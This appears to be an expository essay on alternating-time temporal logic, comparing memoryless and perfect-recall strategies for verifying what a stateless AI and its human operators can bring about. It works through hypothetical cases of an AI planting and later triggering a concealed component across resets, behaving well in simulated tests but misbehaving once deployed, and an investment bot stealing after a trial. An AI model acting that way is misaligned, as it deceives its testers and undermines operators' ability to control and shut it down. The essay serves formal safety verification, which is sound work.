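# Memoryless and perfect-recall strategies in alternating-time temporal logic as models of a stateless AI

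## How ATL represents memory, and what a stateless AI is

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about in a system that other agents also influence. Its central expression is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, which means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever all other agents do. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed ATL in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) for open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment the designer does not control. Earlier temporal logics could express that every run of a system has some property, or that at least one run has it. ATL can also express that a chosen group of agents can ensure that the run has it.

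"Alternating-Time Temporal Logic" uses the example of a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. Whenever the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the controller must be able to keep it outside forever, whatever the train does. Requirements on human control over an AI system can take the same form, with the operators as the controller and the AI as the train.

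Whether an ATL statement is true can depend on what the agents remember. Under a memoryless strategy, an agent chooses its action based only on what it sees now. Under a perfect-recall strategy, its choice can depend on everything it has seen so far. A safety requirement that holds for memoryless strategies can fail when agents have perfect recall. An AI model that begins every conversation with an empty context only partly fits the memoryless reading, because it does remember within a conversation.

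### Concurrent game structures

ATL formulas are true or false at the states of a concurrent game structure. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) uses a version with a finite set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of atomic propositions with a list of the states at which each one is true. A function d gives every agent a nonempty set of available actions at every state. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, and a transition function o maps the current state and those actions to exactly one next state. An agent can therefore be unable to predict the result of its action only if it does not know the current state or the other agents' choices.

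The running example has two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a ring with positions 0, 1 and 2. The robots are equally strong, so the carriage stays put if both push or both wait, and moves if only one pushes. Neither robot alone can bring the carriage to position 1, but together they can if one pushes while the other waits. From position 0, robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 1 forever on its own by waiting at 0 and pushing at 2.

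A path is an infinite sequence of states in which some combination of available actions leads from each state to the next. A joint strategy s_A for a coalition A consists of one strategy for each member. The outcome set out(q, s_A) contains every path that can arise from state q when the members of A follow s_A and the other agents take any available actions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at q if there is some s_A such that φ holds on every path in out(q, s_A).

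This definition puts no restriction on the opponents, the agents outside A, so limits on sight and memory apply only to the coalition. The outcome set includes paths on which the opponents take the most damaging action at every step, even if they could not have known which action that was. When ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is false, φ may still come about, but A cannot guarantee it. Alur and colleagues give a one-step game in which two players each choose 1 or 2, and p becomes true if the choices match. Player 1 cannot enforce p, even though player 2 cannot prevent it.

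### The formulas of ATL and ATL*

The goal inside a strategic formula is a statement about a path, and its building blocks are the temporal operators X ("at the next step"), F ("at some time"), G ("always") and U ("until"). In plain ATL each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ comes with exactly one temporal operator, which applies to formulas that are themselves true or false at a state. With p for any atomic proposition, the grammar is

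φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ)

and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). Formulas can nest. If h is a human operator, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off means that h can act so as always to retain the ability to get the system switched off.

The larger language ATL* drops the pairing of one strategic operator with one temporal operator. It has state formulas φ and path formulas γ:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

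γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | Xγ | γ U γ

In ATL*, a coalition can have a compound goal. Alur and colleagues give an example that no ATL formula expresses: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬request ∨ GF grant). It means that agent a can ensure that either requests eventually stop for good or grants keep coming forever.

### What an agent sees and what it remembers

In the original semantics, a strategy maps every finite sequence of states to an action. This assumes that the agent recognises the exact state of the whole system and remembers all the earlier ones. A modeller can relax either assumption. In *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, Schobbens (2004) studied ATL for agents with a given memory and introduced the labels for the resulting variants. The letters i and I stand for imperfect and perfect information, and r and R stand for memoryless strategies and perfect recall.

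To represent limited observation, we add an equivalence relation ∼ₐ to the structure for each agent a, where q ∼ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell state q from state q′. The agent must have the same available actions in both states, since otherwise it could use them to tell the states apart. In *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, Vester (2013) describes the relation as dividing the states into observation sets, where the agent sees only which set the current state is in. A history is a finite sequence of states that can occur in play. Two histories are indistinguishable to a if they have the same length and a cannot tell their states apart at any position.

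| Semantics | What a strategy of agent a maps to an action | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ir | the current state | none |
| IR | the history of states so far | none |
| ir | the current state | same action in states that a cannot tell apart |
| iR | the history of states so far | same action after histories that a cannot tell apart |

In every row, the action must be available to a at the current state. Strategies that meet the extra condition are *uniform*, and uniformity keeps an agent from acting on information it lacks. Suppose robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. Its plan of waiting at 0 and pushing at 2 is no longer uniform, and Bulling and Jamroga report that no uniform plan, with or without recall, lets it keep the carriage out of position 1.

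An agent with perfect recall in the iR sense always knows how many steps have passed, even if every state looked the same to it, because indistinguishable histories have equal length. Histories list only states, but an agent following a deterministic strategy can reconstruct its own earlier actions from what it saw. This is close to perfect recall in game theory. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the standard breakdown of the game-theoretic notion: players never forget what they did or what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them.

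A memoryless strategy is a perfect-recall strategy that ignores everything except the latest observation. So if γ contains no strategic operators, a true formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ stays true when the agents in A gain perfect recall, and a false one may become true.

Under perfect information, recall adds nothing in plain ATL, and the same formulas are true at the same states under Ir and IR. To find where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p holds on a finite structure, we first mark every state where p holds. We then mark each state from which A has a joint action that leads to a marked state whatever the others do, and repeat until no new state qualifies. From any state added in round n, A has a joint action that leads to a state marked in an earlier round. If A always plays that action in that state, it gets closer to p at every step without needing to remember how it got there. Bulling and Jamroga call the equivalence a folk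 result and extend it to infinite models. The equivalence fails in ATL*, where one strategy may have to achieve two goals. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with two loops, and p holds somewhere on one loop and r somewhere on the other. An agent with recall can go round each loop in turn and achieve F p ∧ F r, but a memoryless agent takes the same loop every time, so it can't achieve both.

The marking argument relies on the coalition recognising the state it is in. If two marked states look alike to an agent but need different actions, the strategy that the argument constructs is not uniform, and the agent may be able to tell the states apart by memory when its current observation is not enough. Memory can help in this way only if the goal is at least two moves away. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) notes that, under the objective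 semantics, only the action at the current state matters for one-step goals, and any such action extends to a uniform memoryless strategy.

### Objective and subjective ability

An agent that cannot identify the current state may have a strategy that works but be unable to know that it does. *Objective* ability requires only that some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state. *Subjective* ability requires that a single uniform strategy succeeds from every state that the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the coalition has several agents, these are the states that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual state.

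Robot 1, which cannot tell position 0 from position 2, can push at both and wait at 1. If the carriage starts at 0, it will then never reach 2, because at 0 it either stays or moves to 1, and at 1 it either stays or returns to 0. Robot 1 therefore has the objective ability to avoid position 2. It lacks the subjective ability because it cannot tell whether the carriage is already at position 2.

Bulling and Jamroga illustrate objective ability with a garbage-collecting robot that runs a program from its producer. The robot need not know that the program works, or why. Vester builds the stronger, subjective requirement into his definition of imperfect information, so "ir" alone can mean different things in different papers. Subjective ability is relevant when the concern is an AI that has to find a working plan from what it can see. Objective ability also covers an AI whose training or operator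 has given it a plan that happens to fit the situation.

### What "stateless" means for an AI model

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore writes the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer, and notes that the model in principle retains no information between calls. OpenAI's documentation uses "stateless" in this sense for each text generation request. Anthropic's uses it for the Messages API, the interface through which programs send requests to its Claude models, where the client has to send the full conversation every time. Statelessness depends on the service as well as the model. With Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, the API can store the conversation, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

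*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how AI coding assistants call a model. The client program sends the model the system prompt, the tool definitions and the complete message history, appends the response to the history and repeats the cycle. The provider keeps no state between calls, but the model processes every earlier turn on every call. If there were only a single call, the model would be a memoryless agent and ir would describe it. But a memoryless function that receives its own transcript on every call can do what an agent that recalls that transcript can do.

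Perfect recall within a conversation is an idealisation that sets an upper bound on what the model remembers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in AI agents, reports that a model does not reliably retrieve what is in its context window, the stretch of text it can attend to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an event is permanently lost once it scrolls out of the window. Assuming the upper bound is reasonable when the question is what an AI could bring about at worst.

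The relevant unit is therefore longer than a single call. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction during which one instance keeps its context, and the episode ends with a reset. The instance can see its whole context until the reset, when it loses access to all of it. An AI is *stateless* if it carries nothing of its own from one episode to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes every episode as the first for an agent that has no store of past episodes.

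*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the information in the weights, the material in the current context, and external memory such as logs, profiles and documents that a product feeds back into later prompts. A stateless AI has the same weights in every episode and keeps its context until the reset, but it has no external store "of its own". A file that an earlier instance left behind is part of the environment, and whether a later instance can read it depends on what that instance observes.

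Let o₀, o₁, …, oₙ be everything the AI's instances have observed since the start of play, and let oᵣ be the first observation after the latest reset. A stateless AI's strategy may depend on oᵣ, …, oₙ. An ir strategy may depend only on oₙ, which is too little memory whenever an episode lasts more than one step, unless the modeller counts the context as part of the state. An iR strategy may depend on the whole sequence from o₀, which is too much once a reset has occurred. For example, an iR agent knows how many steps have passed since the start of play, while a fresh instance cannot tell how many instances came before it.

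Game theory covers this case with a broader term, "imperfect recall". *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies it to any decision problem in which an agent can forget what it once knew, and one of its examples is an AI system that deletes what it has learned about certain patients. ATL's two standard options are the extremes, in which an agent forgets either everything at every step or nothing at all.

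### The two-episode model

The semantics give different results even in a game with only five states. The game has two agents, a (the AI) and h (the human). The AI has the actions x and y, and the human has only the action "wait".

| State | Next state after x | Next state after y | What the AI sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | q1 | q1 | the start |
| q1 | q2 | stop | a fresh episode |
| q2 | stop | bad | a fresh episode |
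| stop | stop | stop | that the system has stopped |
| bad | bad | bad | that the bad event has happened |

Play starts at s, before any instance of the AI is running. The AI makes one decision at q1 in the first episode, is reset, and makes one decision at q2 in the second. We can think of x as planting a concealed component and y as triggering it. Triggering with nothing in place, or planting a second time, sets off an alarm that halts the system. The AI sees nothing at q2 that reveals the planting, so q1 ∼ₐ q2. It recognises the other three states. Because it can see *bad*, the example also meets a condition that Alur and colleagues impose when information is incomplete, that the members of a coalition can observe the propositions in their own goal.

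The formula to check is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad at s, where the proposition *bad* is true only in the state *bad*. Since h can only wait, each strategy of the AI produces exactly one path.

Under ir the AI must take the same action at q1 and q2. If that action is x, the path runs s, q1, q2, stop. If it is y, the path runs s, q1, stop. Neither path contains *bad*, so the formula is false.

Under iR, the AI chooses actions based on its history. It has seen the start and one fresh episode at q1, and the start and two fresh episodes at q2. Because these histories differ in length, a uniform strategy can choose x after the shorter one and y after the longer one. The resulting path is s, q1, q2, bad, and the formula is true.

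Under Ir and IR, the AI can tell q1 from q2, so it can play x in q1 and y in q2 without using memory. The formula is therefore true in both semantics, as it must be, since Ir and IR are equivalent for plain ATL. It is false only when the AI can neither remember the first episode nor see which episode it is in. Either ability is enough for the AI to reach *bad*.

The state s may look idle, since nothing depends on what the AI does there. Its job is to make objective and subjective ability agree. The AI confuses s with no other state, so at s the two notions examine the same single path. At q1 and q2 they come apart:

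| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad at | ir, objective | ir, subjective | iR, objective | iR, subjective | Ir and IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | false | false | true | true | true |
| q1 | false | false | true | false | true |
| q2 | true | false | true | false | true |

When the evaluation starts at q2, the strategy "always y" reaches *bad* immediately, so the AI has the objective ability even without memory. It lacks the subjective ability there because it cannot tell q2 from q1, where the same strategy fails. Perfect recall does not help in the subjective columns, since play has just begun and there is nothing to recall. Without s, it would be hard to separate a disagreement about memory from one about what it takes to have an ability.

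The lower rows matter for nested formulas, because the standard semantics evaluates an inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ as if play began at the current state. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici object in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities* that agents with supposedly perfect recall thereby forget their earlier observations. In the two-episode model under subjective iR, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true at s but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false there, as though the AI lost its ability by taking the first step of the plan. In the alternative semantics studied in the paper, observations carry over into the inner formula, so the AI at q1 would still know that it came from s, and the nested formula would be true.

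The ir verdict at s fits a stateless AI only because no instance was running before q1. Suppose instead that the first instance starts at s and keeps its context until a reset between q1 and q2. Its context at q1 then holds the start and a fresh observation, while the new instance's context at q2 holds only the fresh observation. The AI can therefore answer x at q1 and y at q2, and reach *bad* without carrying anything across the reset. So the ir verdict is right only if there is a reset before q1, and otherwise the iR verdict is right. The game structure is the same in both cases, because a concurrent game structure does not represent when a context begins or ends.

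## The case for memoryless strategies

A defender of memoryless strategies can represent resets in a concurrent game structure by writing each instance's context into the state and letting the AI observe that context. In the two-episode model, if the AI's first instance starts at s, q1 and q2 look different to the AI and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true under ir. If no instance runs before q1, q1 and q2 look the same and the formula is false. "Memoryless" then means that the AI's action depends only on its whole current context.

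This fits the way a language model works. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest viewing such a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling parameters. If the provider doesn't change the weights or settings, fresh instances can differ only in their prompts. Two instances with the same prompt therefore respond in the same way, or with the same probabilities if the sampling is random. The iR strategy that reaches *bad* requires the agent to respond to an input with x and later to an identical input with y. No program of this kind can carry out that strategy, so a verdict that relies on it does not apply to the deployed model.

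ATL's uniformity condition already reflects the idea that a strategy should not depend on information the agent lacks. *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* (Jamroga and Dix, 2006) reports that most proposals for ATL with incomplete information treat only uniform strategies as executable. After a reset, an AI can access neither earlier episodes nor the hidden part of the present state, but imperfect information with perfect recall (iR) still lets its strategy depend on those episodes.

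### Why game theorists model AI agents as forgetful

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that designers often have reasons to make an AI agent forget, and that such forgetting is easier to model than human forgetting because it follows known rules. Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, and the paper disputes the view that this assumption is even safer for software than for people.

One reason to use memoryless strategies is that a developer may test an AI in simulation before releasing it, and the released instance will not know what the simulated one did. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* says that such a test works only if the agent cannot tell simulation from reality. Volkswagen's software in some diesel cars violated this condition by detecting emissions tests. The paper therefore puts test decisions and deployment decisions in the same *information set*, the game-theoretic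 term for a group of decision points a player cannot tell apart.

In one of its examples, the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, and at most twice. The agent gets 0 if it misbehaves in a simulation. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. An agent that always misbehaves escapes testing one time in five, so its expected payoff is 2, while one that always behaves well gets 1. If the agent could recognise deployment, it would behave well in every test, misbehave afterwards and get 10 every time. With these payoffs, always misbehaving is still the better of the two fixed policies, but the test catches an agent that does so four times out of five.

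*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that run across many machines and may have to act on one without the information they had on another. It also treats multiple instances of the same source code, started by users, as a single agent whose parts lack each other's information. In another example, a driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about that driver.

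### What forgetting does to planning

An algorithm can find the best strategy for a single player with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with imperfect recall, it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy achieves a given expected payoff. This holds even for game trees of depth 3 with only one information set. The player has to use the same action probabilities each time it enters an information set, so the expected payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities. Maximising polynomials is hard in general.

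An *ex ante* optimal strategy maximises expected payoff as judged before play starts. Because such strategies are hard to find, the paper also studies two weaker solution concepts, EDT equilibrium and CDT equilibrium. Both require only that the player, on reaching an information set, would not want to change its action there. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the player assumes that a change would apply every time it enters the information set, and under causal decision theory (CDT) that it would apply only this once.

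One of the paper's games shows how much these can differ. The player chooses among L, C and R in one information set and between X and Y in another. The sequence L, R, X yields a payoff of 5, the sequence R, Y yields 1, and every other sequence yields 0.

| Strategy | Expected payoff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | CDT equilibrium only |
| R, then Y | 1 | EDT and CDT equilibrium |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | optimal, and an equilibrium in both senses |

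The first strategy survives under CDT because a single deviation cannot produce both an L and an R. A deployed AI is closer to the EDT assumption, since changing a function's response to an input changes it everywhere that input occurs. Uniform strategies in ATL have the same property.

CDT equilibria are easier to find than optimal strategies, though probably not easy. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximate one is complete for the class CLS if there is an easily computed lower bound on how often the player visits any information set it visits at all. CLS covers problems that a local search such as gradient descent eventually solves, though possibly very slowly.

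A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and with several players there may not be one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, picks again before the kick, and can score only if the two choices match. Any predictable preference for one side helps the goalkeeper, but if both players choose each side with equal probability, the kicker does better by committing to one side. Deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is complete for Σ2P, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

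Some kinds of forgetting are less harmful. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) study players who never enter the same information set twice in one play. For a single such player, the problem is NP-complete and the strategy needs no randomisation. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time under "A-loss recall", where every loss of information comes from the player forgetting an action it took earlier. They show how to convert any game of the first kind into one with A-loss recall, but the new game may be exponentially larger.

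These results do not cover a stateless AI in the two-episode model, because the AI enters the same information set at q1 and again at q2. Game theorists call this *absentmindedness*. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes it by assuming that players always know how many actions have taken place. An instance that cannot count earlier episodes violates that assumption.

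*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tested algorithms on 61 problems from simulation tests, privacy constraints and randomly generated games. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees an optimal answer when it finishes, converged on 27.9% of them. It failed beyond about 100,000 nodes on simulation problems and about 20,000 on the others. A variant of regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, converged on 90.2%. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, both reached 10.38, Gurobi in over four minutes and regret matching in about one second. But regret matching searches only for CDT equilibria, and the paper constructs a case in which it converges to an arbitrarily bad one. An AI may therefore have a damaging strategy even if regret matching finds none.

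### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player gains from memory. It splits the player's information sets just enough to give the player perfect recall, then divides the new payoff by the old one. In one game, a forgetful player can expect a payoff of at most 2/3. With perfect recall the player can expect 3/2, and with perfect information 2. Perfect information yields more because it also reveals a chance event that the player can't learn about from memory alone.

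In their most relevant example, a player called Lenny chooses L or R in each of n rounds and loses his memory after every round. He wins 1 if he plays L in the first half and R in the second, and any other move ends the game with a payoff of 0. With recall he always wins. Without it, his best expected payoff is 2⁻ⁿ, which he can get only by choosing at random. The two-episode model is this game with n = 2, preceded by one move that has no effect. The ir verdict is false because, without recall, all of Lenny's deterministic strategies fail.

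Forgetting can also hurt a player who never enters an information set twice. In one example, Dory sees a random event with n equally likely outcomes and must name the outcome twice, but she forgets it before the second time. Her expected payoff is 1/n, compared with 1 if she had recall. Berker and colleagues prove that forgetting does not reduce a single player's payoff under optimal play if the game has no chance events and no absentmindedness, so the value of recall is then exactly 1. Computing the value of recall is NP-hard in general.

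More memory can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to give money to an investment bot, Bobble, after a free trial. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, an attempt to steal is likely to expose it during the trial, so it cooperates and Alice trusts it. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice anticipates this and doesn't invest, so both lose the gains from investment. Like planting and triggering in the two-episode model, Bobble's plan requires different actions at two moments that look the same to a forgetful agent. This gives developers a reason to keep an AI stateless as well as to model it that way.

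### What carries over to ATL

All these papers use extensive-form games, which are finite trees with numerical payoffs and, often, known probabilities for chance events. ATL uses graphs on which play may continue forever, and its formulas express whether a coalition can guarantee a goal whatever the others do. The complexity results and payoff ratios therefore do not transfer directly, and the equilibrium concepts have no counterpart because ATL models do not include preferences.

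The treatment of information does carry over. A pure strategy in these games assigns one action to each information set, just as a uniform memoryless strategy assigns one action to each observation. We can also adapt the result that recall sometimes gives no advantage. Suppose the AI is the only agent with a real choice, and some perfect-recall strategy reaches the goal without the AI having the same observation twice. The AI then acts at most once on each observation, so a memoryless strategy can assign the same actions and follow the same path to the goal. So for reachability goals like F bad, ir and iR can give different results for a single AI at a given start only if observations repeat or if other agents' moves make a difference, as the chance event does for Dory.

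### How to check a formula under ir

The marking procedure for perfect information can produce strategies that are not uniform, and *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) notes that imperfect-information strategies admit no straightforward procedure of this type. The method that Jamroga and Dix describe, which goes back to Schobbens, fixes a complete strategy first:

1. Take an innermost strategic formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, whose goal γ contains no further strategic operators.
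2. Guess one action for each observation of each agent in A.
3. Delete every transition in which a member of A takes some other action. The paths that remain are the possible outcomes of the guessed strategy.
4. Check that γ holds on every remaining path from the state in question. For subjective ability, check the paths from all states that some member of A confuses with it as well.
5. Find all the states where some guess succeeds, label them with a new proposition, put that proposition in place of the formula, and move outwards to the next operator.

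For F p, step 4 marks the states where p holds, then repeatedly adds any state whose remaining successors are all marked. In the two-episode model, only the guess for "a fresh episode" matters. If the guess is x, the remaining transitions lead from q1 to q2 and from q2 to *stop*, so only *bad* is marked. If it is y, q2 is also marked, but q1 leads to *stop*. State s is not marked under either guess, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false there.

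Step 5 matters when ir represents a fixed program, because it gives each operator its own guess. The procedure can therefore assign the AI two different responses to the same input when it evaluates a nested formula. Under objective ability, for example, it uses the guess y to label q2 as a state where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true. It then uses the guess x to find ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad true at q1, although ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false there. The argument from fixed functions thus fully supports ir only for formulas in which the AI's strategy appears once.

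### The cost of checking

Given a guessed strategy, steps 3 and 4 take polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose positive answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and here the strategy is the proof. Checking a full ATL formula may require solving many such problems, with later ones depending on the answers to earlier ones. The class Δ2P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can query an NP oracle and choose each query based on previous answers. Jamroga and Dix prove that checking ATL under ir is Δ2P-complete, which means that it is in Δ2P and is as hard as any problem in that class.

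They had earlier claimed that the problem was NP-complete, but they had treated negation incorrectly. The claim holds for formulas without negation. Negation matters for safety because a single strategy is enough to prove that an AI can cause harm, while proving that it can't requires ruling out every strategy.

Jamroga and Dix show where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to find truth values for some variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₃". A refuter picks a clause. A verifier then picks a variable in it, declares the variable true or false, and wins if that satisfies the clause. All states that concern the same variable look alike to the verifier, so without memory it must give the variable the same value in every clause. It therefore has a winning strategy only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier with perfect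 recall would remember which clause it was in, so it could declare x₁ true in one clause and false in another, and win even when the puzzle had no solution.

Jamroga and Knapik (2019), in *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*, looked for cases where the problem is easier. It stays Δ2P-complete when an agent confuses states only in pairs, as the AI does in the two-episode model. With a fixed number of observations per agent, checking takes polynomial time, because a program can try every strategy. An AI with two actions and 20 observations has about a million strategies. Trying them all soon becomes impractical when the observation is the whole context, because ten basic observations and episodes of up to five steps allow 111,110 contexts, and a strategy must choose an action for each.

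For ATL*, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can try the strategies one at a time, reusing the same memory. Most of the difficulty lies in checking compound goals. According to *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), memoryless ATL* is already PSPACE-complete under perfect information.

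These bounds are worst cases, and they assume an explicit list of all states, which is often enormous when a system has many components. They still compare well with iR, for which *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) shows that no general algorithm exists. Memoryless strategies also allow richer models. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) add operators for granting and revoking actions to a version of ATL that also describes knowledge, and checking remains Δ2P-complete. These operators could naturally model someone who can take permissions away from an AI.

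### What the observation relation must include

A memoryless verdict is only as reliable as the relation ∼ₐ, which specifies the states the AI can't tell apart. If the prompt at q2 contains a later date than the prompt at q1, the AI can use the date to choose x at q1 and y at q2, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true under ir. A ticket number or a file left by an earlier instance would also let the AI distinguish the two states. For a language model, q1 ∼ₐ q2 requires that the two inputs be identical, including the system prompt and any tool output, because a program can respond to any difference in its input.

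Kovarik and colleagues make a similar assumption, that an AI cannot distinguish a well-built simulation from reality, and acknowledge that it can be problematic. In ATL, each additional distinction the AI can draw enlarges its set of uniform strategies. For a formula with a single strategic operator, this can add abilities but never remove them. A modeller whose ∼ₐ separates states that the AI cannot tell apart may therefore overestimate what it can do, while one whose ∼ₐ relates states that it can tell apart may wrongly conclude that it cannot bring about *bad*.

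## The case for perfect recall

A modeller who assumes too little memory, like one who overlooks a date in the prompt, omits some strategies that the AI could carry out. The check may then wrongly show that the AI cannot reach *bad*. Assuming perfect recall prevents such omissions due to memory, because no agent can remember more than everything it has observed.

### The conservative argument

Perfect-recall strategies include the memoryless ones and everything in between. If an agent keeps only its last ten observations, or a summary of fixed length, its action is still a function of its observation history, and iR allows every function of that kind. For a goal γ without strategic operators, two inferences are therefore safe:

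- If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is false under iR, it is false for every weaker memory.
- If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true under ir, it is true for every stronger memory.

When the goal is F bad, a proof under iR that the AI cannot force harm holds however much the AI remembers, so it applies even if nobody has measured the AI's memory. A harmful strategy found under ir also still works if the AI turns out to remember more.

This argument applies to a stateless AI as long as its observations show where a context begins, because an agent with perfect recall can ignore everything before the latest reset. Perfect recall also covers some traces left by earlier instances that the modeller has overlooked. If one instance writes down what it saw and a later one finds the note, the later instance learns only what is in the AI's observation history, which an iR strategy could already use.

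The protection does not extend to the observation relation ∼ₐ. From a note written by somebody else, or a log of the system's hidden state, the AI can learn things that it could not learn by remembering its own observations, and the modeller has to account for this information in ∼ₐ.

This caution leads to false alarms, such as the iR verdict on the two-episode model when the AI is a fixed program that gets the same prompt at q1 and q2. But a developer who relies on the ir verdict has to be right about the resets and about everything that can carry over from one episode to the next. If the iR verdict had been "false", the developer would not have had to be right about either.

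### Claims about what humans can do

The two inferences also hold for human agents, but for them the reassuring verdict is usually "true". If *off* means that the system is off, a proof of ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off under iR shows only that an operator with unlimited memory can switch it off, and an operator who forgets may be unable to.

Bulling and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shell game. A shuffler puts a ball in one of two open shells while the guesser watches, then turns the shells over, and the guesser picks one. The two states with closed shells look the same to the guesser. With recall, the guesser picks the shell that held the ball. A memoryless strategy has to make the same pick in both states, so it loses in one of them.

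We can turn this into a game about shutdown. An AI starts a process on one of two machines while the operator watches. The status display then goes blank, and the operator has one chance to cut the power to one of them. The system is off if the operator picks the right machine. At the start, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true under iR and false under ir.

| Claim | If proved under ir | If proved under iR |
|---|---|---|
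| The AI can force harm | also true with more memory | may be false with less |
| The AI cannot force harm | may be false with more memory | also true with less |
| The humans can force shutdown | also true with more memory | may be false with less |

Remembering one of two machines is easy, but an iR strategy may depend on the entire history of play, however long. Operators can keep logs, so ir is often too strict for them. Still, someone who proves ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off under iR should check whether a person could follow the strategy behind the proof. The four standard semantics are awkward here because they give all agents the same kind of memory, whereas a cautious analyst would err toward assuming more memory for the AI and less for the humans.

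### Perfect recall as "the realistic case"

Some researchers defend iR as a description of language-model agents, not only as a cautious bound. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents. For systems with several agents, it calls imperfect information with perfect recall "the realistic case", because the agents "do not observe each other's internal reasoning".

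Agents do not see each other's reasoning, which is a good reason for the i in iR (imperfect information) but not for the R (perfect recall), because it is also true of agents that forget everything at each step. The survey's definition of the verification problem provides a better reason for perfect recall, since an agent there generates its plan from a task description and an observation history. This supports perfect recall within an episode, but not across a reset.

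The survey also understates what a program can check. Its text ties undecidability to perfect recall, but its table of verification complexity lists ATL with imperfect information as undecidable without any condition. Jamroga and Dix proved that the problem is Δ2P-complete for memoryless strategies (ir), and even with perfect recall (iR) it is decidable for a single agent.

Existing verification work offers little guidance. Dantas and colleagues found two studies in their corpus that verify multi-agent systems, and neither uses ATL. One represents a group of manufacturing robots as a single automaton. The other, AgentVerify, uses one finite-state machine in which the language model is a component that may return any answer. This kind of model needs no assumption about memory, because if no sequence of answers leads to *bad*, no strategy does, whatever the AI remembers. But if some sequence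 does, the check cannot distinguish an AI that can force the harm from one that would need luck or other people's mistakes.

### Why model checking under iR is undecidable

Citing unpublished work by Yannakakis, Alur and colleagues reported in their paper on ATL that no algorithm can check every formula under iR. A full proof appeared only in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof uses Turing machines, simple model computers in which a head with finitely many internal states moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. The proof turns each machine M into a three-agent game in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true at the start if and only if M runs forever when started on an empty tape.

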